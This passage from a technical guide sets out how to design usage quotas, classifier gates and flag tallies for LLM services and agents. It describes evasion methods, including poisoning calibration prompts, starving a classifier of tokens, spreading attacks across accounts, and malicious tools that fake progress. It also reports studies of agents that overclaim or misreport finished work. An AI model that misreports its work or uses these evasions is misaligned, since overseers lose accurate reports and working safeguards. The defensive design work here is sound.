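But the stored prompts need protection. If an attacker replaces 1% of them with harmful prompts that score very high, those prompts use up the 1% allowance and raise the threshold above almost all other scores. With 10 such prompts in a set of 1,000, the reset probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

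### When no score arrives

A classifier sometimes returns no score because it has crashed, timed out, or run out of tokens. Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 output tokens, none of them returned a score, because hidden reasoning had used all the tokens. With 500 tokens, they returned 299 of 300 scores and separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

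The number of tokens o3 needs to return a score depends on the prompt. With simple harmless prompts, it returned a score half the time at a limit of 46 tokens and about 90% of the time at 59. The harmful prompts in the test, which also contained text added by an attacker, required limits of 117 and 164 tokens for the same rates. At 70 tokens, o3 scored none of the 10 harmful prompts Leong tried. A team that tested only ordinary requests could choose a 70-token limit because nearly every check succeeded, and then get no scores for harmful requests like these.

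The effect of an empty reply depends on how the gate's software handles it. Leong's software recorded it as 1.0, the highest risk, and at first this made several models seem to rate even harmless prompts as dangerous. If it had recorded 0 instead, a gate using it would have let every harmful prompt through. The software also stored scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 for two models. A gate should therefore accept only a number within the expected range and treat anything else as a missing score, with a separate rule and log entry for such cases.

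As with a broken usage counter, that rule can let the request through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Shield to Target* that a hard cap on a checker's work still leaves a choice between unreviewed actions and blocked work.

Microsoft has chosen to fail open. If its Azure filter is down or too slow, Microsoft says, "your request will still complete without content filtering". The response carries the usual success code, and only an error message inside the filter results shows that the answer wasn't checked. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older page, advises developers to look for this error. Developers who want to fail closed can withhold any answer that comes with this error, but those who don't know about it will assume the filter approved the answer.

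The older page also describes an option that shows users an answer while the filter is still checking it. This removes the delay, but the warning may appear up to about 1,000 characters after the harmful passage. The option may be acceptable for rude language, but it is a poor choice for dangerous instructions, which the user can copy before the warning arrives.

### Choosing what to do without a score

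When the classifier is down and gives no score, the cost formula still applies, with *p* set to the general rate of harmful requests. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, failing closed is worthwhile only when a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. In a ten-minute outage, failing closed would refuse about 3,500 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Failing open would let through an average of one harmful request every three such outages, compared with the one a day that the classifier misses when it is working.

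This favors failing open for ordinary questions, as long as outages don't depend on the content. Leong's token test shows that they can. If harmful prompts are more likely to get no score, a missing score is evidence of harm. An attacker who can overload the checker can also send harmful requests while it is down.

The operator can reduce how often this choice arises by giving the checker its own capacity. If the checker and the main model share a rate limit, heavy traffic can leave the checker without tokens when it has the most to check. The operator should size that capacity for peak traffic and for the longest inputs the gate accepts.

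A small fallback classifier can take over when the main one fails. Leong used DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3, and took about two hours to train on an Apple computer. Attackers who could study it fooled it on 47 of 100 harmful prompts, so it would be weak as a permanent classifier, but during a ten-minute outage it is much better than no check. The fallback should run on different servers from the main classifier, so that the same fault doesn't disable both. It also needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.8 may mean quite different things on different classifiers.

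If the fallback fails too, the default should depend on what the action could damage. When a developer asks why a test fails, the gate can let the model answer and score the exchange later. When an agent wants to delete a database, send an email or publish code, *H* is much larger and the action may be impossible to undo, so the gate should hold it until a check succeeds or a person approves it. Reading files usually falls in between, since a file may contain passwords that the agent could later send elsewhere.

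Holding an action is often better than refusing it, because many scores are only temporarily missing. The gate can retry once with a higher token limit, which would have fixed nearly all the failures in Leong's 16-token test. If the retry fails, the gate should apply the default, since each further retry costs money and keeps the user waiting.

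## Combining the limit and the score in one gate

The simplest way to combine the two checks is to refuse any request that fails either one, so the gate admits a request only if *u* < *L* and *s*(*x*) < *t*. Passing one check doesn't make up for failing the other, because each measures something the other doesn't.

The drawback is that the gate refuses more harmless requests than either check would alone. Suppose the quota refuses 1% of harmless requests and the classifier flags 0.5% (both figures are illustrative, like all those for the invented assistant). If the two checks are independent, a harmless request passes both with a probability of 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.5%, so the gate refuses about 1.5% of harmless requests.

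At 500,000 requests a day, the quota's 1% refusal rate means 5,000 refusals. Nearly all of them fall on the 180 heavy accounts on unusually busy days, because a typical account sends 40 requests and never gets near its cap. The heavy accounts send about 108,000 requests a day and would lose about 5% of them to the two checks together, while a typical account would lose 0.5%.

### What a quota does for content risk

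A quota limits the number of attempts, but the number it allows is usually far too high to prevent a miss. If the classifier misses 2% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one miss in *N* attempts is

1 − 0.98^*N*

The chance of at least one miss is 18% for 10 attempts and 64% for 50. At the 1,000 requests that the $20 cap allows, a miss is almost certain. To keep the chance below 5%, the operator would have to limit everyone to two requests a day.

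The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that query *i* produces the harmful behavior. The paper measured how often a model gave out dangerous information rather than how often a classifier missed it, but the arithmetic is the same. The total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

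A small test can therefore be badly misleading. If a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests, a test of 100 such requests has a 90% chance of finding no misses, yet someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few most effective queries, and that the risk grows predictably with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most effective one among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for planning but too rough for setting an exact limit.

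### Limiting flags instead of requests

The classifier flags 98% of this requester's attempts, so the operator can limit flags instead of requests. A flag tally does this by keeping a running count or sum of an account's risky scores, with its own limit. If the gate stops an account at its third flag, a requester who sends nothing but harmful requests gets one through only if the classifier misses at least one of the first three. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

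*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who tallies a user's suspicious requests and responds in stages. Classifiers block and log each suspicious request. Repeated requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. If the logged incidents are serious enough, a person reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

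But harmless accounts collect flags too. A heavy user who averages three false flags a day reaches the limit on about 58% of days, compared with about 0.1% for a typical user. Across the assistant's 10,000 accounts, the tally would stop about 115 harmless accounts a day, roughly 104 of them belonging to heavy users.

| Account stopped at | Chance that a harmful request gets through | Heavy user stopped | Typical user stopped |
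|---|---|---|---|
| 1st flag | 2% | 95% of days | 18% of days |
| 3rd flag | 5.9% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 5th flag | 9.6% | 18% | under 0.001% |
| 10th flag | 18% | 0.1% | almost never |

Raising the limit to ten flags keeps the heavy user from reaching it, but a harmful request is then as likely to get through as it would be in ten attempts with no tally.

When an agent works through a long task, the timing of flags matters as well as their count. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a monitor full marks only if its first flag comes while the harm is taking place. A count that reaches three after the agent has finished is useful as evidence, but it comes too late to prevent harm in that run.

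### Adjusting the tally for heavy use

A simple count is the same for three flags in 600 requests as for three flags in a row. One way to distinguish them is to let unflagged requests lower the count. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) uses a similar method to detect groups of accounts that manipulate a platform. It gives suspicious periods positive scores and other periods negative ones, then adds up the scores for the periods in which an account was active. Being active doesn't necessarily raise an account's total, because the positive and negative scores can cancel out.

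*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a statistical test that also limits false alarms over a whole sequence. Applied to flags, it works as follows:

1. Choose the highest flag rate that is normal for a harmless account, *p*₀, and a higher rate that would suggest misuse, *r*.
2. Start the account's tally at 1.
3. Multiply the tally by *r*/*p*₀ after each flagged request and by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*₀) after each unflagged one.
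4. Stop the account if the tally reaches a set limit.

The original test averages the result over many values of *r*, but one value is enough for an example. With *p*₀ at 0.5% and *r* at 5%, a flag multiplies the tally by 10 and an unflagged request multiplies it by about 0.955. If the limit is 1,000, three flags in a row still stop the account, so someone who sends only harmful requests has the same 5.9% chance as before. But if the tally starts at 1 each morning, a harmless account reaches the limit on at most 0.1% of days, however many requests it sends.

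This is because a harmless request leaves the tally unchanged on average (0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 0.955 is about 1). A tally that starts at 1, can't go below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. The requests needn't be independent, but the chance of a false flag must be at most 0.5% for each request, whatever came before.

This version has a serious weakness, because every unflagged request lowers the tally. After 600 of them, it would take 16 flags in a row to reach the limit. The operator can fix this by keeping the tally from falling below 1. A false flag then raises it from 1 to 10, and the chance that it goes on to reach 1,000 before falling back to 1 is at most 1%. With an average of three false flags a day, the heavy user is stopped on at most about 3% of days, which is worse than 0.1% but far better than 58%.

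A requester who mixes occasional harmful requests into a lot of ordinary work can still stay below the limit, since about 50 unflagged requests cancel out one flag. A quota of 1,000 requests a day restricts an account using this method to about 20 harmful requests a day.

The normal flag rate also has to suit the user. If the classifier flags 5% of a security team's legitimate requests, this tally would typically stop the team after about a hundred requests, so such customers need a higher *p*₀.

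An operator who doesn't trust an assumed rate can set the limit from data instead. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents, takes the highest value that a running score reaches in each acceptable sequence and sets a limit that few of those values exceed. For a flag tally, the sequences could be past days of harmless use. A tally can also decay over time, as in *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for finance agents that keeps a risk total for each session and reduces it as the session goes on. *FinHarness* gives the evidence to the agent, which can still approve the request, so an operator who wants a firm limit would have to let the gate act directly on the total.

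### When attempts depend on one another

All these calculations assume that each harmful request has a 2% chance of getting past the classifier, whoever sends it. At the other extreme, the classifier might miss every request from 2% of harmful requesters, perhaps because of the subject they ask about, and catch every request from the other 98%. The average miss rate would be the same, but a given requester's chance of success would stay at 2% even after 1,000 attempts. The requesters it misses would never be flagged, and only the quota would limit them, to 1,000 answers a day.

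Dependence between attempts can also help the requester. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, so 1 − 0.98^*N* can be too low. Jones and colleagues don't cover this case because they assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the ones they tested.

False flags are not independent either. When the gate refuses a harmless user's request, the user will often reword it and try again. If the classifier flags two rewordings as well, the user has three flags from one harmless request. If this happened after every false flag, a typical user would reach the third flag on 18% of days instead of 0.1%.

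The operator could count the first few rewordings of a denied request as one flag, since a second attempt is normal, and send the account for review if they continue. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats repeated near-copies of denied requests as a strong sign that someone is trying to get around the refusal.

Sometimes requests are dangerous in combination even though no single one is harmful enough to flag. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested monitors on 336 scenarios, including attacks spread over separate sessions. For a classifier that judged each session separately, 96.2% of the flags it raised were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of attacks. Adding up its flags wouldn't help much, since most attacks produced none.

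Isak and Dressman replace the single total with a checklist for each user. Experts list the components an attack requires, a model ticks off those that earlier answers have supplied, and the system flags the user when enough of a list is complete. This caught 75% of attacks. Repeating a request adds nothing to the list, so heavy use alone doesn't get a user flagged. But the ticks are permanent, so a security researcher who uses the assistant for years might eventually be flagged for honest work. The method also covers only the attacks experts have written down.

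### When one person has many accounts

With three flags allowed on each of *m* accounts, the chance that at least one harmful request gets through is 1 − 0.98^(3*m*), or about 95% for 50 accounts. To counter this, the operator can add up suspicion across accounts that send similar requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which a model that needs little compute scores each request and software groups it with similar ones. If the request scores high, or the sum of the highest scores in its group is high enough, a second model reads the related requests together and decides.

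Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. It caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught 55% at the same rate of wrong refusals. The improvement is worthwhile, but 1.47% is a lot, because if the invented assistant had 50,000 conversations a day, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 735 of them. The monitor's advantage also shrank in their tests as harmless traffic grew, and harmful requests are about a hundred times rarer in the assistant's traffic than harmful conversations were in this test.

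Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that ambiguous old requests stayed in its memory too long and caused false flags. Any tally without an expiry date is likely to have the same problem. They also found that people reused variants of the same attempt on different accounts, which gave the monitor more evidence than a single account would have.

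A limit on flags can be useful even if the requester can open another account, because opening one takes time. Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by this delay. Without safeguards, someone who makes *Q* useful requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* of them. If getting around the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) more days, the person reaches the same chance of causing harm only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. To estimate *E*(*r*), the developer pays testers to get harmful requests answered. The testers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

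With the illustrative error rates and a three-flag limit, an account yields an average of 0.06 harmful answers before the gate stops it. Someone who needs 30 answers would use about 490 accounts, which would cost about $1,500 at the $3 per verified account that Cheng reported, plus the time to obtain them. A single answer would take about 17 accounts on average and cost $51. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests.

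### Charging more for risky requests

The gate could reduce an account's allowance as its scores rise, instead of stopping the account outright. Suppose the third flag cut the daily cap from $20 to $5. A heavy user with three false flags could still do some work. But $5 covers 250 average requests, and a requester with 250 attempts is still 99% likely to get one through.

Another option is to count each request as 1 + 20*s* units, where *s* is its score, toward a daily allowance of 1,000 units. An account can then make 714 requests that score 0.02, which use 1.4 units each, but only 90 that score 0.5, which use 11 units each. The gate should also keep its ordinary threshold, since few operators would want to answer 90 requests a day that each have an even chance of being harmful.

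Under this scheme, a heavy user whose 600 requests score 0.02 on average uses 840 units and stays within the allowance. If the same user's work involves security and scores 0.05 on average, the allowance covers only 500 requests. The operator still needs the $20 cap, because the units depend on the score and not on the cost of the call.

The scheme's protection depends heavily on whether the scores are calibrated. The total charge can't exceed 1,000, so the scores of a day's admitted requests can't add up to more than 50. If each score were a true probability, the gate would admit fewer than 50 harmful requests per account per day on average, which is a weak limit. But if only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, true probabilities would average 0.0001, compared with 0.02 for the current scores. The operator could then charge 1 + 1,000*p* units per request. The average charge would be 1.1 units,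 and the expected number of harmful requests admitted would stay below one. With uncalibrated scores, the same formula would charge 21 units for an ordinary request and stop the account after 47 requests.

Researchers have tested risk charges mainly on agents, where one risky step can lead to another. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent's whole workflow one risk budget, so an early risky step leaves less for later ones. Rules and a model's score set the charge for each step. Before an action, the system samples several possible outcomes, gives the worst ones the most weight, and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget. With a Llama 3 model, the success rate fell from 88% to 44% for attacks through the user's prompt, and from 46% to 14% for attacks through outside material such as tool results. These are large reductions, but an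 operator could hardly rely on a check that still lets 44% of prompt attacks succeed.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) measures the charge in dollars of loss that the operator probably couldn't recover. In one simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate a total exposure of at most $250,000. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy, every order passed its own check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With a shared budget and correct charges, no run exceeded the limit.

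When the charges were half of what they should have been, 32% of runs exceeded the limit without any warning. Charges that were four times too high let through only 5% of the proposed spending, but somebody would soon notice that, so Mohammadi recommends erring on the high side. Even when individual charges were correct, 59% of runs exceeded the limit if one event made all the purchases harder to reverse at the same time.

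### The ideal rule and the case for a fixed ceiling

With perfect information, the operator would know four quantities for each request: the cost *c* of the call, the value *v* of answering after subtracting *c*, the probability *p* that the request is harmful, and the harm *H* that answering would do if it is. The operator would then admit the set of requests that maximizes the total of *v* − *pH* while keeping the total of *c* within the budget.

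Spending *c* on one request leaves less for others. If the last dollar of budget could produce an extra *μ* dollars of value elsewhere, the request uses up *μc* of value. The gate should therefore admit it when

*v* − *pH* − *μc* > 0

*μ* is a Lagrange multiplier, which here measures the value that one more unit of budget would add. It is zero if the budget will last the day anyway. In that case, if only harmless requests have value, *v* = (1 − *p*)*B* and the rule reduces to the earlier threshold, so the gate should refuse when *p* is above *B*/(*B* + *H*).

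When the budget is scarce, the acceptable risk falls as the cost of a call rises. Suppose a call is worth $1 and could cause $1,000 of harm. With plenty of budget, the gate should accept a probability of harm of up to 0.1%. If *μ* is 20, a two-cent call uses up $0.40 of value, and the highest acceptable probability falls to 0.06%. A call that costs five cents or more isn't worth making even if it is certain to be harmless.

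Refusing a request that fails either check is a crude version of the ideal rule. It sets *μ* to zero until the account reaches its limit and to infinity afterwards. This wastes some value, because the gate may use up the last of an allowance on trivial requests and then refuse an important one.

The case for keeping the fixed ceiling is that the account's use is recorded, while *v*, *p*, *H* and *μ* have to be estimated. For example, the stolen key's ordinary coding requests would all seem worth admitting. Estimation errors also don't cancel out, because the rule is more likely to admit requests whose value is overestimated or whose risk is underestimated.

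The ideal rule is therefore best used below a ceiling, to decide which requests get the remaining budget. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) splits the work similarly for agents. The model only proposes an action, and a deterministic program prices it against the remaining reserve, so no guarantee depends on the model following its prompt.

### Order of checks

The gate should normally run the checks that take the least compute first. It looks up the flag tally, checks the quota and makes the reservation, then scores the request. If the score reaches the threshold, the gate returns the reservation and adds to the tally. Otherwise it calls the model and continues as before.

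The quota check takes almost no time. In Mohammadi's test, checking and updating three levels of budget took a median of 2.6 microseconds, though a counter shared between servers would take longer. But if the thief keeps sending 20 requests a second after the quota runs out, scoring them all would cost about $22 an hour or more at the $0.30 per 1,000 requests that Leong paid for GPT-5.1.

A gate that checks the quota first doesn't score the requests it refuses for being over quota. If an account uses up its allowance and then starts asking for malware, those requests won't be added to the account's tally of flagged requests. A reasonable compromise is to score a small random sample of the over-quota requests, within a fixed budget.

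The flag tally can also lag behind simultaneous requests, just as a spending counter can. If someone sends 50 harmful requests at once, the gate may check them all against a tally of zero, and the chance that at least one gets through returns to 64%. To prevent this, the gate can hold each answer until it has scored all earlier requests from the account, then check the tally again before releasing the answer. Scoring usually takes less time than answering, so most users would hardly notice the delay.

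### Whether refused requests count

A spending quota should record what each request cost. A request that the gate refuses for lack of quota costs almost nothing, and one that the classifier stops before the model call costs only the scoring. If the gate withholds an answer after the model has written it, the operator has paid for the full call. Charging the user for an answer withheld by mistake seems unfair, but a heavy user with three a day would pay only about six cents for them.

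A limit on attempts should also count requests refused for their content. If an allowance of 1,000 requests counted only those that the gate admitted, a requester who sent only harmful requests could make about 50,000 attempts before running out, and would get 1,000 harmful answers instead of 20. The flag tally should prevent this, but it won't if the gate has linked the flags to the wrong account or an operator has switched the tally off. Counting every attempt that reaches the classifier is an easy second safeguard.

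The gate shouldn't count requests refused for lack of quota against a daily allowance. Otherwise, in a sliding window, a program that kept retrying could keep its count above the limit and never get back in. The operator can control rapid retries with a separate limit on requests per second.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can reveal information even if the gate doesn't explain it. Researchers studied this problem in databases long before LLMs. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes a system in which a user asks for totals, averages or maximums, and an auditor denies any query whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal something private.

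Suppose three people have different secret salaries, and the user has learned from the database that the highest is $90,000. The user now asks for the higher of the first two people's salaries. If that is also $90,000, the answer doesn't reveal any one person's salary, so the auditor can give it. If it is lower, the third person must earn $90,000, so the auditor refuses. But the user knows this rule, so the refusal also reveals the third person's salary.

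Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the auditor decide using only the past queries, their answers and the new query, all of which the user already has. The user could then predict any refusal, so a refusal would reveal nothing new. In the salary example, the auditor would have to refuse the second query whatever the true answer was. This protects the data, but the auditor also refuses some queries that would have been safe to answer. The title of a later version, *Denials leak information* (2014), states the underlying problem.

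A quota refusal nearly meets this condition. It depends on the published limit and the account's use, so a user who can see the counter can predict it. The operator loses little by stating the reason plainly.

A content refusal can't meet the condition unless the operator gives users the classifier, which would reveal far more than any refusal. The requester learns from each decision whether a text scored above or below the threshold. The gate can reveal less by hiding the score, and the quota and the flag tally both limit how many decisions a requester can collect. Checking the quota first also helps, because an account that has used up its quota gets the same refusal for every text.

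Risk-based charges can undo this protection. If users can see their remaining allowance and the gate charges 1 + 20*s* units for a request with score *s*, they can calculate the score from the change in the balance. A charge of 1.4 units means a score of 0.02. Hiding the balance would prevent this, but honest users would no longer know how much of their allowance was left. The operator could instead charge in a few broad bands, say 1 unit for scores below 0.1 and 5 for scores from 0.1 to 0.5, so that the balance reveals only the band.

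An attacker can also learn about the limit from continued service. Zhang and colleagues describe a malicious tool that uses each further call from an agent as evidence that its last reply stayed below the spending guard's limit, and adjusts the size of its replies accordingly. Hiding a spending limit therefore gives weak protection. The operator should set the limit low enough that someone who knows it exactly and uses all of it still can't do unacceptable damage.

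## Handling a request that arrives after the limit is reached

Suppose an account on the example coding assistant has spent its $20 limit and its owner sends another request. The gate can refuse the request until the counter resets. It can also delay the request, shorten the answer, switch to a cheaper model, ask a person to decide, or extend the budget if the task is making progress. Most of these alternatives annoy users less than a refusal, but under several of them the limit no longer caps spending.

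| Response | When it fits | Effect on total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse until reset | Work that can wait, possible theft | Bounded in each period |
| Delay | Short bursts, background jobs | Bounded only if the request waits for new allowance |
| Shorten the answer | Summaries, simple questions | Slower, not bounded |
| Use a cheaper model | Routine work | Slower, not bounded |
| Ask a person | Unusual, valuable work | Bounded by what the person approves |
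| Extend on verified progress | Long tasks with steps that software can check | Bounded by the highest step |

When a budget runs out, Cloudflare (2026) blocks further requests by default, but customers can choose to send them to a cheaper model. The thief in the earlier example, who costs $1,440 an hour, would still cost $288 an hour on a model at a fifth of the price, or $864 an hour on the original model with answers cut from 1,000 tokens to 200. Both changes only slow the loss, so the fallback needs its own hard limit. A limit of an extra $2 a day on the cheaper model would cover 500 average requests and keep the account's total cost to at most $22 a day.

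The fallback model also needs a content check tuned to it, because an attacker might deliberately use up their allowance to reach a model with a weaker check.

Delaying requests works well for bursts but not for an account that regularly exceeds its allowance. If an account sends 1,500 average-sized requests a day and its allowance covers 1,000, the queue grows by 500 a day, and the gate eventually has to refuse some requests.

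### How often fixed caps stop good work

Zhang and colleagues, who measured how malicious tools run up an agent's bill, also tested their defenses on harmless work. One defense allowed at most five consecutive turns with tool calls, and it interrupted all 60 long harmless workflows at turn 6. The workflows needed 8 to 12 steps, so this was inevitable, and we can infer little from it about a limit of 20 or 30. But it shows that a limit chosen to stop attacks can make an agent useless for long tasks.

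The researchers then made the step limit depend on how fast the retained context was growing. The new limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, though a separate $0.10 spending cap still stopped seven. The full set of defenses still blocked all 41 recorded attacks, but the checks on input size and growth caught every attack first, so the attacks barely tested the relaxed step limit.

In the separate test of 24 workflows, 13 finished under a fixed $0.10 budget and 22 under a growing one. The growing budget rose to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer. The average session cost more with the growing budget ($0.113, compared with $0.099), but each completed task cost less (about $0.12, compared with $0.18).

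The size of the advantage is uncertain. The fixed budget completed 9 of 12 tasks when its session ran second but only 4 of 12 when it ran first, probably because the provider had not yet cached any of the input and charged full price for it. The growing budget completed 11 of 12 in either position. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a fixed budget of $0.16, which might have completed just as many tasks. Milestones would still have an advantage over a larger fixed cap, because a run that gets stuck early never receives the extra money.

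Raising the limit often doesn't make a failing run succeed. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, and many runs hit that limit. With the limit lifted, some agents improved substantially, but most runs still fell short of what the underlying model achieved by doing the work directly.

### Why the agent's own report must not release money

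Asking an agent how far it has got is easier for an operator than checking milestones, but less reliable, because agents' reports about their own work are often wrong.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files that fit easily within the models' context. The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the gap. A system that raised the budget whenever an agent said it had finished another file would have granted increases for many files the agent had not read.

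Using a stronger model doesn't reliably fix this. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent's reports of completing a task were correct 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker agent's. But the stronger agent never reported failure, while the weaker one did so 142 times.

An agent's progress reports can also change when its progress doesn't. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) took away a tool that an agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of reports that wrongly called the task complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Other reports understated progress. In a customer service test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the correct stage at fewer than 12% of mid-task checkpoints, usually because they named a stage they had already passed. A budget tied to such reports would give too little to some agents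 that were working properly.

A second model that reads the agent's work isn't always a good substitute for checking the result. In a pilot reported in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of work, but a separate simulation of users found no gain or a decline in 56% of them. Of the changes that a strong judge model accepted, 44% made things worse. The judge did much better on a task where the work itself contained the evidence of success.

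A malicious tool could also raise the budget by feeding the agent text that says the task is nearly done. The program that runs the agent should therefore check each milestone against something neither the agent nor its tools can change. For the coding assistant, this could be a test that the operator runs on a separate machine.

The milestone must also match what the user wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong branch and reported "Done". A milestone that required only passing tests would have released the money.

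An agent's report can still be useful as a reason to stop. If it wrongly reports that it can't finish, the mistake can end a good run early but can't push usage above the cap. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked five models how much more budget a task would need and whether they could still finish it. The models usually underestimated the budget they needed. In runs that eventually failed, they still expected success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. But stopping when a model called the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

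### Steering a run before halting it

Microsoft's TokenOps tries to reduce a run's cost before stopping it. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from the information it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps limits the length of the answer or halts the run. At the cap, it halts the run and refuses every later call until an operator resumes the run. Microsoft treats halting as a last resort because stopping a legitimate run itself causes an outage.

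In the 27 trials, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 (67%) to 26 (96%). A system built to keep runs under a cap should do well on this measure, while a run without controls fails it by costing too much, even if its answer is perfect. TokenOps doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so an agent that stops searching and gives a poor answer can still count as a success.

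The baseline also had no controls, so the comparison can't show whether steering works better than a simple hard cap. Steering is still a sensible default because a run that gets a warning has a chance to finish, but only the halt at the end guarantees the limit.

### Tasks left half finished

Refusing a chat message usually does the user little harm, but refusing a request in the middle of an agent's task can cause problems by leaving the work half done. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. The customer has paid for two parts of a trip that can't go ahead. The same thing would happen if the agent's usage budget ran out after the second booking.

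The system logs every tool call and pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a step fails, the system retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes the completed steps, starting with those that depend on others. If the step failed because the budget ran out, the gate should skip the retries and alternatives, which would only add to usage.

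Undoing an agent's actions is not always reliable. An agent can't unsend an email, and Perera and colleagues' system treats a tool with no known reversing action as having changed nothing. The reversing action can also fail, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offered any way to roll back changes.

An agent that waits for the reset and then resumes may repeat an action it has already taken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of five agent frameworks in which restoring a run from a saved state could lead to a double payment. Before an agent resumes, the program that runs it should check the log for actions that have already taken effect.

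The simplest remedy is to reserve some money for finishing or undoing work. The agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gets a budget update after it uses each tenth of its allowance and an instruction to finish at nine tenths. The agent can ignore that instruction, so to protect the reserve, the gate has to refuse new work from that point and admit only the calls needed to finish or clean up.

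With a $2 budget for each run of the invented assistant, a 10% reserve is $0.20. That is too little for one call at the illustrative 39,000-token output limit, for which the gate must set aside $0.40. With a 4,000-token limit, the gate must set aside only $0.05 per call, so the reserve covers eight average calls in a row. Cleanup by ordinary code needs no model calls. Before starting a sequence of actions that are hard to reverse, the gate should check that enough budget remains to finish it.

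### Emergencies and exemptions

A user may also reach the limit at a bad moment. IT Brew interviewed a consultant who had to wait 13 hours and 54 minutes before he could use his design tool again. Sometimes he waits, but when his website needs an emergency update, he pays for extra usage. At other times he moves the work to another company's tool, which can feel like starting from scratch. Consumers will face such limits too. iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) reports that Apple plans daily limits for its Siri AI assistant.

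A thief with a stolen key can make any request sound urgent, so the gate should offer every account a small extension regardless of how the request is worded. If the invented assistant let each of its 10,000 users claim an extra $5 once a month, this would add at most $50,000 to a usual monthly bill of about $300,000. Users should have to log in again to claim the extension, so that a stolen key isn't enough. If someone might be in danger, the refusal message can list emergency phone numbers without calling the model.

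Larger exemptions need a person's approval, and they tend to outlast the reason for them. An exempt account is also more valuable to steal. The operator should therefore give the account a higher cap with an end date, and never remove the cap.

### Separate allowances against lockout

An attacker who uses up a shared budget locks everyone else out, as happened with the stolen key in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can also happen within a single task, when a malicious tool spends the money needed for the real work.

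Separate budgets keep one exhausted limit from blocking other work. Cloudflare lets an operator set a budget for each user, team or automated agent, so the operator can cut off an overspending documentation bot without affecting the one that reviews code. Uber limits employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, and Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) notes that spending on one tool doesn't reduce the budget for another.

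An operator usually can't reserve the full cap for every account. The invented assistant's 10,000 caps of $20 add up to $200,000, far more than its overall budget of $15,000 a day. The operator can instead guarantee each established account $1 a day, which takes $10,000, and let everyone draw on the other $5,000 up to their own caps. A typical user spends $0.80 and never needs the shared part. The 180 heavy users need about $11 each from it, or $1,980 in total.

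A thief could take up to $19 of the shared money with each stolen key, so it would take about 160 keys to leave the heavy users short. Typical users could keep working even then. The drawback is that nobody else can use the guaranteed money an idle account leaves unspent.

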